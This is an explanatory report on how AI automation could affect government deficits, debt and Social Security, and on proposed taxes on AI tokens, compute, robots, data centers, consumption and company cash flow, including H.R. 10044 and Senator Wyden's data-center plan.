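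Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, found that spending is just as important in the European Union. In their main scenario, the proportion of tasks that machines do rises by 5 percentage points in private business and by 2.5 points in public services such as schools and hospitals. The change in the deficit, as a share of value added, is

1.196 × ΔE − 0.174 × ΔL,

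where ΔE is the change in public services' share of value added and ΔL is the change in the labor share. The 0.174 is the gap between the average EU tax rates on labor (37.0 percent) and capital (19.6 percent). The 1.196 is one plus the consumption tax rate, because governments lose consumption tax when the economy shifts from private purchases to public services.

If public services grow as fast as demand for them, their share of value added barely changes. The labor share falls by about 4.5 points, and the deficit rises by 0.87 points even though output grows by 12 percent. If governments instead keep services at today's level, the deficit falls by 1.54 points. They could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but demand would grow by 11.3 percent.

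The deficit rises most in countries that tax labor much more than capital. The increase ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia. If foreign investors finance and own the new machines, the EU deficit grows even with services held at today's level, because much of the income leaves the country.

Bastani and colleagues assume that AI causes no unemployment and that pensions and other cash benefits grow with the economy. If benefits rose only with prices, their cost would fall by about 2 points of value added, which would more than offset the 0.87 points. But pensioners would then fall behind everyone else, as American retirees do in the projections by Dynan and colleagues.

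### When the gains go to owners

The rising-inequality scenario reduces American debt by 10 points more than the shared-growth scenario because the federal government collects a larger share of income from rich households. This advantage disappears in the capital-wins scenario, where the gains go only to owners. Productivity growth rises by twice as much as in the rising-inequality scenario, but debt falls by the same 49 points.

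To get this result, Dynan and colleagues estimate the tax rate on the new capital income. They assume that half of this income comes from new investments that earn only a normal return, and that it is taxed at about 10 percent. The other half comes from existing assets and economic rent. Companies pay 21 percent corporate tax on this half, and shareholders pay an effective 9 percent on what remains, for a total of 28 percent (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). The average of 10 and 28 percent is 19 percent, which they lower to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

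If the extra income went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, the government would collect 25.9 percent of it, and debt would fall by 94 percentage points, to about 81 percent of GDP. The low tax on capital therefore cancels nearly all the benefit of the faster growth.

Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that debt would fall below its current share of GDP if the government taxed these gains at ordinary rates. That would be true if capital income were taxed at 25.9 percent overall and growth didn't slow. But taxing capital gains like wages when people sell their shares would not be enough. Dynan and colleagues' 9 percent rate for shareholders already starts from 25.9 percent, which they cut to a third because owners can put off selling, or never sell.

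If Congress taxed capital gains every year at the full 25.9 percent, whether or not people sold their assets, the rate on existing assets and rent would rise from 28 to 41 percent. The average rate on all the new capital income would be about 20 percent after the same allowance for evasion. Debt would fall by roughly 71 points instead of 49 and end up close to today's level. The actual improvement would be smaller, because higher taxes on capital would discourage some investment.

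Dynan and colleagues also leave out the revenue lost in the capital-wins scenario because the government taxes capital income at a lower rate than the wages it replaces. If the 6 percent of workers who lose their jobs earned average pay, their wages would be about 2 percent of GDP by 2056. Taxing that income at 15 percent instead of, say, 25 percent would cost about 0.2 percent of GDP a year. This loss is small, but larger than the 0.14 percent gain in revenue under shared growth.

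### When displaced workers find no new jobs

In the job-losses scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time, but debt falls by as much as it does without the job losses. This is because Dynan and colleagues assume that the people who still have jobs make up for the lost work, perhaps by working longer hours. If those workers didn't, GDP would be lower and debt would fall by less.

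Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports an earlier Yale analysis in which debt would reach 118 percent of GDP in 2035 without an AI boom, but 100.3 percent with faster productivity growth and full employment. If many workers left the labor force and each received $5,500 a year in federal support, debt would be around 108 percent. If they each received $42,000, about the value of average retirement benefits, it would be 112 percent. Job losses could therefore cancel about 43 to 66 percent of the reduction in debt.

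In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) reach a similar result for yearly deficits. They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, but that side effects specific to AI could reverse more than half of that reduction.

Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives figures for several of these side effects. By 2036, 6 million fewer people might be working, and better medicine might mean 3 million more people of retirement age. Higher interest rates would cost about $60 billion, and an AI arms race could add over $350 billion to defense spending across the decade. The interest and defense costs are small compared with a gain of $2.2 trillion a year, so most of the loss probably comes from fewer workers, longer lives and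 the lower tax on capital.

Price and Suresh are the most pessimistic. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2026), a report for the research institute RAND, they consider cases in which AI replaces 10 percent of workers or all of them. Their results depend on whether those workers find new jobs and on whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only what the AI costs to run.

An example shows why jobs and prices matter so much. Suppose AI that costs almost nothing to run replaces an employee who earns $300,000 a year. The federal government had been collecting about $98,000 a year in payroll and income tax on that salary, assuming an income tax rate of 22 percent. The employer saves about $316,000, including its half of the payroll tax. If all of that becomes profit for the employer or the AI company, the corporate tax on it is about $66,000.

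| Change in yearly federal revenue | The worker finds a similar job | The worker finds no job |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep the saving as profit | $66,000 more | $32,000 less |
| Competition passes the saving to customers | No change | $98,000 less |

The table omits any tax that shareholders pay on the profit and the time people spend looking for work. The time spent searching is presumably why Price and Suresh expect a shock as large as a recession even if displaced workers eventually find jobs with similar pay.

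For the low-paid service workers in the earlier example, corporate tax on the savings roughly replaced the lost taxes on wages. It falls well short here because high earners pay more income tax. Price and Suresh likewise expect the loss of well-paid office jobs to reduce federal revenue disproportionately. They estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labor.

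When cheap AI lowers prices, total tax revenue also depends on what customers do with the money they save. If they spend it on other things, it becomes someone else's taxable income. If they don't, or if prices fall across the economy, revenue could drop in dollars even though the country produces as much as before. Deflation would also make the government's existing debt harder to repay, because the amount owed in dollars would stay the same.

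Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor income, which is more realistic than Price and Suresh's figure of 84 percent for 2024. The higher figure overstates the revenue at risk because it counts all individual income tax, including tax on dividends and capital gains.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Assumption about growth or jobs | Result |
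|---|---|---|---|
| Iselin and Nunn | US revenue in 2030 | GDP grows 3.3% a year | Up to $216bn higher |
| Harris and colleagues | US deficit by 2036 | Once-in-a-generation rise in productivity | About 2% of GDP instead of 6%, before side effects |
| Dynan and colleagues | US debt in 2056 | GDP is 16% to 35% higher | 39 to 49 points of GDP lower |
| Price and Suresh | US revenue | AI replaces 10% or 100% of workers | Highly vulnerable |
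| Bastani and colleagues | EU deficit | Output is 12% to 14% higher | 0.87 points higher or 1.54 lower, depending on public services |

The sharpest contrast, between Price and Suresh on one side and Dynan and colleagues on the other, comes mostly from their assumptions about output. Dynan and colleagues' capital-wins scenario assumes that machines fully replace the work of displaced people and that someone buys everything the machines produce. Price and Suresh point out that most households pay for what they buy out of wages, so lost jobs would also reduce other companies' sales and the taxes on those sales.

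Dynan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which arises because rich owners save more of their income than workers do, but they leave it out of their estimates. Their estimate of 49 points is therefore optimistic if job losses are large and the government does nothing to support spending. Harris and colleagues find that the deficit depends far more on GDP growth than on any other assumption.

### Social Security depends on wages

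Even if total revenue rises, a program funded by its own tax can run short. Social Security pays for benefits mostly with payroll taxes, plus a trust fund that holds past surpluses. In the rising-inequality scenario, the federal government as a whole does better than with shared growth, but Social Security collects less.

Social Security is already short of money. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026) says the retirement fund will run out in late 2032. If Congress let it draw on the separate disability fund, the two together would last until the third quarter of 2034. After that, the program's income would cover 83 percent of scheduled benefits.

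Much of the shortfall comes from an aging population, low birth rates and lower immigration, but the tax base has also weakened. About 90 percent of covered earnings were below the payroll tax ceiling in 1983, compared with 83 percent in 2020, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*. Krugman, in *Social Security is Facing a Political Crisis*, also blames the shift of income from labor to capital. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College adds that employers are paying a larger share of compensation as health benefits, which are exempt from the tax.

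AI would help Social Security if it raised wages, because payroll taxes would rise immediately while existing retirees' benefits would still follow prices. But in the capital-wins scenario, people who keep their jobs get no raise from a 35 percent increase in GDP, and the 6 percent who lose their jobs stop paying payroll tax. If taxable wages in 2034 were 10 percent lower than the trustees expect, Social Security could pay only about 75 percent of benefits instead of 83 percent, assuming nearly all its income came from payroll tax.

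Congress could cover the gap in Social Security's funding with other revenue, such as corporate tax. But President Franklin Roosevelt gave the program its own tax so that workers would feel they had earned their benefits and no later politician could take them away. Dynan and colleagues think that relying heavily on general revenue would weaken the idea that benefits are earned.

Congress could instead raise the payroll tax. The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites an official estimate that raising the combined rate from 12.4 to 16.65 percent would close the long-term gap. If taxable wages were 10 percent lower than expected, the rate would have to be about 18.5 percent to raise the same amount.

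## Should AI use, computing power or robots be taxed?

Taxes on AI use, computing power or robots would recover some of the revenue that governments lose when software replaces people. Many economists oppose them because businesses buy all three to produce other things, and taxing what businesses buy tends to waste resources. The best economic case is for a small tax on automation, of up to about 5 percent, for as long as displaced workers have trouble finding other jobs. The main bill in Congress would start at 2 to 3 percent, which would prevent few layoffs and could pay for only a small part of a jobs program on the scale its sponsors have in mind.

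### Three possible tax bases

AI companies count and bill the use of their models in tokens. A token tax is a tax on that use, either a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. The AI company pays it and probably passes some of it on to customers.

A compute tax falls on the computing power that AI models use, and whoever buys the chips or runs the data center pays it. A robot tax falls on machines that do physical work, and the company that buys or rents them pays it.

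| | Token tax | Compute tax | Robot tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax base | Use of AI models | Chips, computer time or electricity | Robots, or the services they provide |
| Who pays | AI company | Chip buyer or data center operator | Company using the robot |
| Measure | Number of tokens, or their value | Purchase price, hours, kilowatt-hours or rent | Purchase price or rental price |
| Ways to avoid it | Redefine the token, or run a model in-house | Use more efficient models, or computers abroad | Redesign the machine to fall outside the definition |

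Robots are especially hard to define. An industrial arm is clearly a robot, but self-checkout tills and combine harvesters also replace human work. A robot tax would also collect nothing from Firm B, the invented company with twenty workers, because it runs on software.

A government could instead tax the replacement of workers, whatever replaces them. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, think this would be fairly simple when a call center swaps its staff for chatbots. It is much harder when a law firm just hires fewer new associates, or when a new company, like Firm B, starts out with machines and never has any staff to replace. Congress could list the kinds of work that people must do and tax companies that use machines for that work, but legislators would struggle to agree on the list, and it would soon be out of date.

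### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced H.R. 10044, a token tax bill, on August 6, 2026, according to the official congressional record (*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). It would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses, according to a summary by PRIA, a site that tracks legislation (*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*). The sponsors call it a tax on big AI companies, but neither their announcement nor PRIA's summary gives a minimum size.

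Each company would pay the larger of two amounts: 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process, or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including certain transactions with affiliated companies.

A company that sells $1 billion of AI services at market prices would owe $30 million, because 3 percent of its revenue is more than 2 percent of the value of its tokens. The token calculation determines the tax only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as could happen if a company gives away most of its service or uses most of its tokens itself. A company that earned $1 billion but processed $2 billion worth of tokens would owe $40 million.

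These rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise with unemployment above that. According to PRIA, the bill uses a measure called U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. It leaves out people who retire early or go back to college after losing a job to AI. It also includes people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, so a recession that began with a banking crisis would raise the tax on AI.

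Some business leaders support such a tax. Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10 percent on its token use. Bill Gates also favors taxing tokens and robots.

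All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, home building and repairing infrastructure. The jobs would have to be at least 30 hours a week and come with health insurance and paid family leave. A person would have to do the main duties, so nobody could use a grant to pay for an AI system. Each year, up to a fifth of the fund could go to training.

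### What a 3 percent tax would do

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so a 3 percent tax on it would have come to about $510 million. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and the tax would have nearly doubled it if Anthropic couldn't have passed the tax on to customers. Casar (2026) argues in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that an AI tax has an advantage over a corporate income tax because it brings in money even if employers lay people off before AI companies make a profit.

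The sums are small compared with the problem the bill is meant to solve. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year, enough to fund about 25,000 public jobs at $80,000 each in pay and benefits. At the same cost per job, employing the 3 million people out of work in one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios would take $240 billion a year. Raising that much would require a 60 percent tax rate, even if AI companies' taxable sales reached $400 billion a year.

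The computer scientist Serena Booth, quoted in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), defends the bill as preparation. She argues that the tax will raise little money if AI companies are wrong about replacing millions of workers, and that the program will already exist if they are right. This is a good reason to set up the program early, but how much it could do in a crisis would depend on how steeply the tax rate rises.

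The sponsors also want to offset the payroll tax that employers save when they automate a job. The company that replaced 850 service workers with software saved $2.6 million, its half of the payroll tax on their $34 million of wages. If the software costs $10 million a year, a 3 percent tax adds only $300,000. The rate would need to be 26 percent to match the employer's payroll tax saving, and about 266 percent to make the software as expensive as the workers.

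A 3 percent tax would prevent automation only where software is barely cheaper than people. Automation adds least to output in those cases, so the economy would lose little by delaying it.

Gordon and Patel think lawmakers haven't decided whether they want to slow AI down or raise money from it. A tax high enough to cut AI use sharply would shrink its own base, while a tax low enough to raise money reliably would not slow AI much. The act is meant to do both by raising the tax rate as unemployment rises, so it would slow AI most when the jobs program needed the most money.

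### Taxes on data centers

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposes taxing data centers instead of tokens. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026) would require operators of American data centers to pay a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts. New data centers would also lose some existing tax breaks, including full expensing of equipment. According to *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), Wyden released draft legislation on October 23. He wants to use the money to help displaced workers.

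A company that runs its own AI service in its own data center has no rental income to tax. For the largest operators and users, Wyden's August plan would therefore estimate a minimum taxable amount from annual expenses such as wages and electricity, a portion of the cost of the buildings and equipment, and a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on that minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever is higher.

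The invented $10 billion data center described earlier costs about $1.85 billion a year in depreciation, electricity and wages. With a 15 percent markup, its minimum receipts would be $2.1 billion, and a 3 percent tax would be $64 million even if the owner used all the computers itself. If the owner rented them out for $2.5 billion, it would owe $75 million, about a quarter of its $305 million profit.

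Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, object to taxing receipts because a low rate can take a large part of the profit. A 4 percent tax takes 40 percent of profit at a company with a 10 percent margin, and 200 percent at one with a 2 percent margin. Large operators could probably pass some of the tax on to their customers through higher prices, but Wyden means it to fall mainly on the operators.

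Ending full expensing would raise less over time than it first appears to, because companies would still claim the same deductions later. Lautz and colleagues estimate that a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner, which would end full expensing for many AI data centers, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. They estimate that it would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose money every year from 2034 to 2036.

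Another option is to tax electricity, which meters already measure. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The invented data center would owe $17.5 million. Virginia has become the first state to tax data centers' electricity, although TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that the state kept its sales tax exemption for their equipment. Such taxes are harder to apply to data centers that generate their own power, because no utility measures what they use.

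### Why economists object to taxing inputs

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published the main theoretical argument against these taxes in 1971. They showed that a government should tax what households earn and buy, without distorting firms' choice of inputs. Their proof assumes that the government can set taxes on households freely and that firms don't keep untaxed economic rent.

Suppose an insurer can process a claim with AI for $9.00 or with older software for $9.50. A 10 percent tax on AI raises the price of using AI to $9.90, so the insurer uses the older software. The government collects nothing, and each claim uses up 50 cents more of the economy's resources. If the government had taxed insurance policies instead, it would have collected revenue and the insurer would still have used AI, the cheaper method.

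Taxes on inputs also pile up when a product passes through several companies. In the next table, an AI company sells access to its model to a software firm. The software firm builds a tool for a claims processor, which sells an automated service to the insurer. Each of the three sellers adds $100 of value and pays a 10 percent tax on its sales of AI services.

| Seller | Cost plus $100 of value added | Tax | Price |
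|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | $100.00 | $10.00 | $110.00 |
| Software firm | $210.00 | $21.00 | $231.00 |
| Claims processor | $331.00 | $33.10 | $364.10 |

The total tax is $64.10 on $300 of value added, so the real rate is about 21 percent. If one company did all three steps, it would owe $30 and could charge $330. The tax therefore gives companies a reason to merge even if they work better apart. Michel makes this objection to compute taxes and quotes the economist Brian Albrecht, who calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be".

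H.R. 10044 could have the same effect, since it covers companies that sell access to models as well as those that develop them. How much tax accumulated would depend on how many companies along the chain counted as sellers. At 3 percent the distortion would be small, but it would grow quickly if high unemployment raised the rate.

In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar answered the objection about inputs by saying that AI use will grow as unemployment grows, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. This explains why the tax would be a convenient way to fund a jobs program, but it doesn't address the waste, and Congress could pay for the same program from any tax.

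Casar also argues that the tax system favors AI because it taxes wages but not AI. In Diamond and Mirrlees's model, that difference is no reason to tax AI. A tax on wages discourages some people from working, but firms still make the best use of everyone who does want to work. This assumes that a clerk who loses a job can soon find another. If the clerk stays unemployed, the economy loses what the clerk would have produced, so replacing the clerk with software may be wasteful even though it saves the insurer money.

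### Final users now, computing power later

Korinek and Lockwood apply this reasoning to AI. While people still do most of the consuming, they would allow taxes on tokens, digital services and robot services only when the buyer is the final user. For example, a household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot could owe tax on it, but a company that uses the same chatbot to write client reports would not. A general tax might still apply to what the company sells.

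Governments could collect this through a value-added tax (VAT) or a sales tax. Under a VAT, every company in the insurance example would pay 10 percent on its sales and get back the tax it had paid on its purchases. The total would be $30 however many companies were involved, and the insurer would get that $30 back too.

But a tax on households' AI subscriptions alone would miss most of an automated firm's activity. Firm B spends $350 million on compute and model access, all of it as a business input. To reach Firm B's income, the tax would have to cover whatever Firm B sells to households, which would make it a general consumption tax.

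Korinek and Lockwood would save taxes on compute and robots for a much later stage, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and reinvest it without any person consuming it. A tax on household spending would then miss most of what the economy produced, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow.

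In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. Suppose the systems own $10 trillion of capital that grows by 10 percent a year. A 4 percent tax raises $400 billion in the first year and leaves the capital growing by 6 percent a year. A 10 percent tax raises $1 trillion every year but stops the capital from growing. After about 16 years, the lower tax would raise more each year than the higher one.

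The rule has an exception even before that stage. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that taxes on robots, computing power or tokens can steer companies toward technology that makes workers more productive. This can be worthwhile if compensating workers who lose their jobs is expensive. But it stops working once AI can do nearly everything people can, because little human work is then left for the technology to complement.

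### The case for a small tax

Several economists have calculated how high a robot tax should be when a government can't fully compensate the people who lose from automation. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. Older routine workers can't change occupation, but young people can choose one that robots don't threaten.

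In the model, the government can't tell which workers are stuck in routine jobs, so it can't give them money directly and can only tax people by income. A robot tax raises routine workers' wages relative to everyone else's, so the government can redistribute less through income taxes, which discourage work. The best robot tax starts at about 5 percent and falls to zero over roughly three decades, as the stuck workers retire.

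Costinot and Werning reach a similar rate with a different method in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). They use evidence on how robots have changed wages at different income levels and find that the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. The best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising, because it depends on how much one more robot would add to inequality.

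H.R. 10044's starting rates are in this range, but partly by coincidence. These calculations are about industrial robots, which mostly replaced workers with modest pay, whereas AI may replace many people who earn a lot. If coding software replaced 300 engineers earning $250,000 each, a tax that saved their jobs would protect some of the best-paid people in the company, and the inequality argument for the tax would be much weaker.

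In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms automate too much because each ignores the sales that other firms lose when its former workers stop spending. This would be a reason to tax automation regardless of which workers it replaces.

Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers. Replacing one worker with AI saves a firm $15,000 a year. The worker then spends less, which reduces the ten firms' combined profit by $20,000, or $2,000 each. The firm that automated is $13,000 better off, while the other nine together lose $18,000. If every firm does the same, each saves $15,000 but loses $20,000, leaving it $5,000 worse off. A firm can't avoid a loss by keeping its worker, because it would still lose sales when the others automated. With more competitors, each firm bears a smaller share of the harm it causes.

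A tax of $18,000 per replaced worker would make each firm pay for the profit it costs the others, and no firm would automate. Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income, taxes on capital income, retraining and giving workers shares in their firms cannot fully correct the problem, because none of these policies makes a firm pay for the sales lost when it automates.

Their argument depends on displaced workers staying out of work or taking much worse jobs. If the worker in the example soon finds a job with similar pay, the other firms lose almost nothing. The loss is also smaller if the AI supplier and the firm's owners spend their gains on other products. They propose taxing the replacement of workers. A token tax is a poor substitute because it charges a nurse who uses AI to write up notes at the same rate as a company that has dismissed its nurses.

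Firms also ignore some benefits they create for others. Lautz and colleagues point out that most of the gains from new technology go to people other than the innovators, which is the usual argument for subsidizing research. The right policy depends on whether these benefits are larger than the lost sales. The benefits are probably larger when unemployment is low, so the case for taxing automation is strongest in a slump with high long-term unemployment.

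### Can a government collect a token tax?

AI companies already track tokens for billing, which could make a token tax easier to administer. But Wamhoff and colleagues note that each company defines its own tokens, and the same prompt can produce different counts in different models. If Congress charged a fixed amount per token, a company could cut its tax by making each token longer.

H.R. 10044 mostly avoids this problem because it taxes the tokens' value, not their number. If a company made its tokens twice as long and charged twice as much for each, it would owe the same tax. But tokens that nobody buys, such as those a company uses for its own research, are still hard to value. Auditors could look at what the company charges customers for comparable tokens, but some companies may not sell any.

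When token prices fall, a tax on their value raises less per token, while a fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price. Suppose the price of a million tokens drops from $10 to $1 and use grows fivefold. A 2 percent tax on value would then raise half as much as before. A fixed tax of 20 cents per million tokens would raise five times as much, but it would rise from 2 percent of the price to 20 percent.

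So far, AI use has grown fast enough to make up for lower prices, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. A tax on computing power used for training is more at risk of losing revenue, as Gordon and Patel point out, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power.

Critics also doubt that a tax on AI could raise enough money. Michel cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027 and notes that even a 100 percent tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. That is true, but no one has proposed closing the deficit this way. A 3 percent tax on $1.4 trillion would raise $42 billion if it didn't reduce the spending, enough to pay for about 525,000 jobs at $80,000 each.

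Michel and Lautz and colleagues also expect a tax on AI inputs or data centers to push investment abroad. Muresianu adds that countries that were slow to adopt technology have often fallen behind, and compares taxing AI to taxing railroads in the nineteenth century. Casar accepts that his tax would slow adoption by large companies, and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because it would give workers more time to adapt. He rejects the argument about competition with China as a race to the bottom.

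A data center tax is more likely than a token tax to drive business abroad. A data center in Canada can serve American customers without owing Wyden's tax, and his August plan left open how to address that. A token tax can be charged where the customer is, as sales taxes are, if it also applies to foreign sellers. Companies could still move some of the work abroad. For example, an American insurer could have an Irish subsidiary buy the tokens, process the claims and send back only the decisions.

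A company can also avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use, on its own computers. Under H.R. 10044 the company would then owe the tax itself, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. To tax Firm B, which never had a larger staff, the government would have to estimate how many people the firm would have hired without AI.

A tax on computing power handles this case better, because the servers use electricity no matter which model they run or who owns the model. Wyden's plan exempts a company's own computer department only if it is small and serves the company's workforce, so Firm B might well owe the tax if it ran its models on $700 million of its own equipment to serve customers.

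## Would taxes on consumption, profits or wealth work better?

Taxes on consumption, profits and wealth would all reach income that a payroll tax misses at a highly automated firm. In theory, a consumption tax does the least harm to investment, but it collects little each year from owners who save nearly everything they make. A profit tax reaches those owners sooner, although companies can shift profits abroad and use past losses to delay payment. A wealth tax reaches them most directly, but California voters rejected one in November 2026.

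### What a consumption tax reaches

Suppose Firm A and Firm B, the invented companies with $1 billion in revenue each, sell everything to households, and the government charges a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT). Each firm's customers pay $100 million in tax, which the firm and its suppliers send to the government. The amount is the same even though one firm has 5,000 workers and the other has twenty.

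A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effects as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the consumption tax adds a fraction τ to every price, the matching rate on wages and wealth is τ/(1 + τ).

A 25 percent tax on top of prices has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages and wealth. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and has no savings, a retired owner has $100,000 in savings and no wages, and both spend all they have this year. Under the consumption tax, each buys $80,000 of goods and pays $20,000 in tax. Under the tax on wages and wealth, the government takes $20,000 of the worker's wages and $20,000 of the owner's savings, leaving each with $80,000 to spend. A tax on wages alone would take nothing from the owner.

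The owner can't avoid the tax by waiting to spend. If the savings earn 5 percent and the owner spends them a year later, the $105,000 buys $84,000 of goods after tax. A 20 percent levy at the start would have left $80,000, which would also have grown to $84,000. Either way, the owner earns the full 5 percent on what is left, so the tax doesn't discourage saving.

Taxes in the United States total about 25 percent of GDP, and households consume about two thirds of national income. Korinek and Lockwood divide the first figure by the second to estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace every current tax. A $100 pair of shoes would then cost $137.50. By their formula, the tax is equivalent to taxing all wages at 27 percent and taking 27 percent of all existing wealth once.

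The estimate assumes the tax covers everything households consume. If exemptions and evasion left 30 percent of consumption untaxed, the rate would have to be about 54 percent.

Weinzierl thinks shifting toward consumption taxes would be a smaller change than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and the American income tax lets people deduct many kinds of saving, so for most households it works much like a tax on spending.

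### Objections to taxing consumption

Poor households spend nearly all their income and rich households save much of theirs, so a flat consumption tax takes a larger share of a poor household's income. The usual remedy is a rebate. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone gets the same cash payment, which makes the tax and payment together progressive even though the tax rate is flat.

A rebate that cost 5 percent of GDP would raise the required rate from 37.5 to 45 percent and pay each American roughly $4,700 a year. Someone who spent $20,000 a year, including tax, would pay about $6,200 in tax and get $4,700 back, for a net tax of 7.5 percent of their spending. Someone who spent $500,000 would pay a net 30 percent. Weinzierl would rather use the money to subsidize work, because he doubts that cash payments alone would help a society cope with mass joblessness.

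Switching to a consumption tax would be hard on people who have already paid income tax on their savings. A retiree who saved out of taxed wages for forty years would pay tax again when she spent the money. Phasing the tax in would reduce the harm, but it would also give people a reason to spend early.

High rates also encourage evasion. With a 37.5 percent tax, a plumber's $1,000 job would cost $1,375, and many customers would prefer to pay cash without a receipt. Even honest households would buy less and do more for themselves, because the tax covers only what they buy. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of someone who washes dishes by hand because the tax has made a dishwasher too expensive. The waste grows roughly with the square of the rate, so a 37.5 percent tax causes about 25 times as much as a 7.5 percent sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher rates on goods that go with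 untaxed activities, but Weinzierl isn't convinced that the gain would justify the complexity.

Consumption can also shrink when wages do, because displaced workers buy less and the owners who gain from automation save more of their income. If household consumption fell from two thirds of national income to half, the consumption tax rate needed to fund today's government would rise from 37.5 to 50 percent. Cash payments to people without work would limit the fall in consumption, because recipients would spend most of the money and pay tax on what they spend.

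Unspent wealth is the most serious problem for taxing automated firms. Firm B's founder has a $160 million share of the firm's yearly profit. If the founder spent $5 million a year, a 37.5 percent consumption tax would collect about $1.4 million, compared with the $33.6 million that the current corporate tax collects on the founder's share.

Defenders of consumption taxes reply that unspent profit stays invested and grows, so the government collects more when the founder or an heir spends it. That is correct if someone does spend it, but the government has to pay pensions in the meantime. Wealth also gives its owner political influence and control over companies, and a consumption tax doesn't reach either.

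### Taxing profits but not the normal return

A cash-flow tax applies to the money a company takes in minus the money it pays out. The company can deduct the full cost of investments immediately but can't deduct interest. In its pure form, the tax also gives companies a refund when they lose money.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on computers that last a year, its investors require an 8 percent return, and the cash-flow tax is 30 percent. The company gets $30 million back at the start, which is worth $32.4 million a year later. The table shows what happens if the computers earn exactly the normal return, much more, or much less.

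| | Normal return | Economic rent | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts after a year | $108m | $150m | $40m |
| Tax on receipts | $32.4m | $45.0m | $12.0m |
| Value of the earlier refund | $32.4m | $32.4m | $32.4m |
| **Government's net gain** | **$0** | **$12.6m** | **−$20.4m** |

The government ends up with 30 percent of whatever the computers earn above $108 million and bears 30 percent of any shortfall. The normal return goes untaxed, as it does under full expensing.

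The American corporate tax already allows full expensing of equipment, but it generally lets companies deduct interest too, and the combination can make bad investments profitable. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 8 percent to buy a server that brings in only $106 a year later. Without taxes it would lose $2. With a 21 percent tax, the immediate deduction saves $21, worth $22.68 a year later. The company then pays $20.58 in tax, which is 21 percent of the $98 left after subtracting $8 of interest from its receipts. It comes out 10 cents ahead. Ending the interest deduction would remove this subsidy without taxing the normal return.

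Refunds for losses are harder to arrange. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a cash-flow tax has to treat gains and losses alike, so the government must refund part of a company's losses, and few governments want to send checks to failing companies. They also warn that a very high profit may be the reward for taking a risk that usually ends in failure.

Suppose ten AI companies each invest $10 billion. Nine lose everything and the tenth brings in $108 billion. As a group, investors earn the normal 8 percent on their $100 billion, so there is no rent, although the winner looks hugely profitable. A 30 percent cash-flow tax with refunds would leave their return at 8 percent. A 30 percent windfall tax on the winner's receipts above $10.8 billion would take $29.2 billion. The group would get back only $78.8 billion of its $100 billion, so investors who expected the tax wouldn't have invested.

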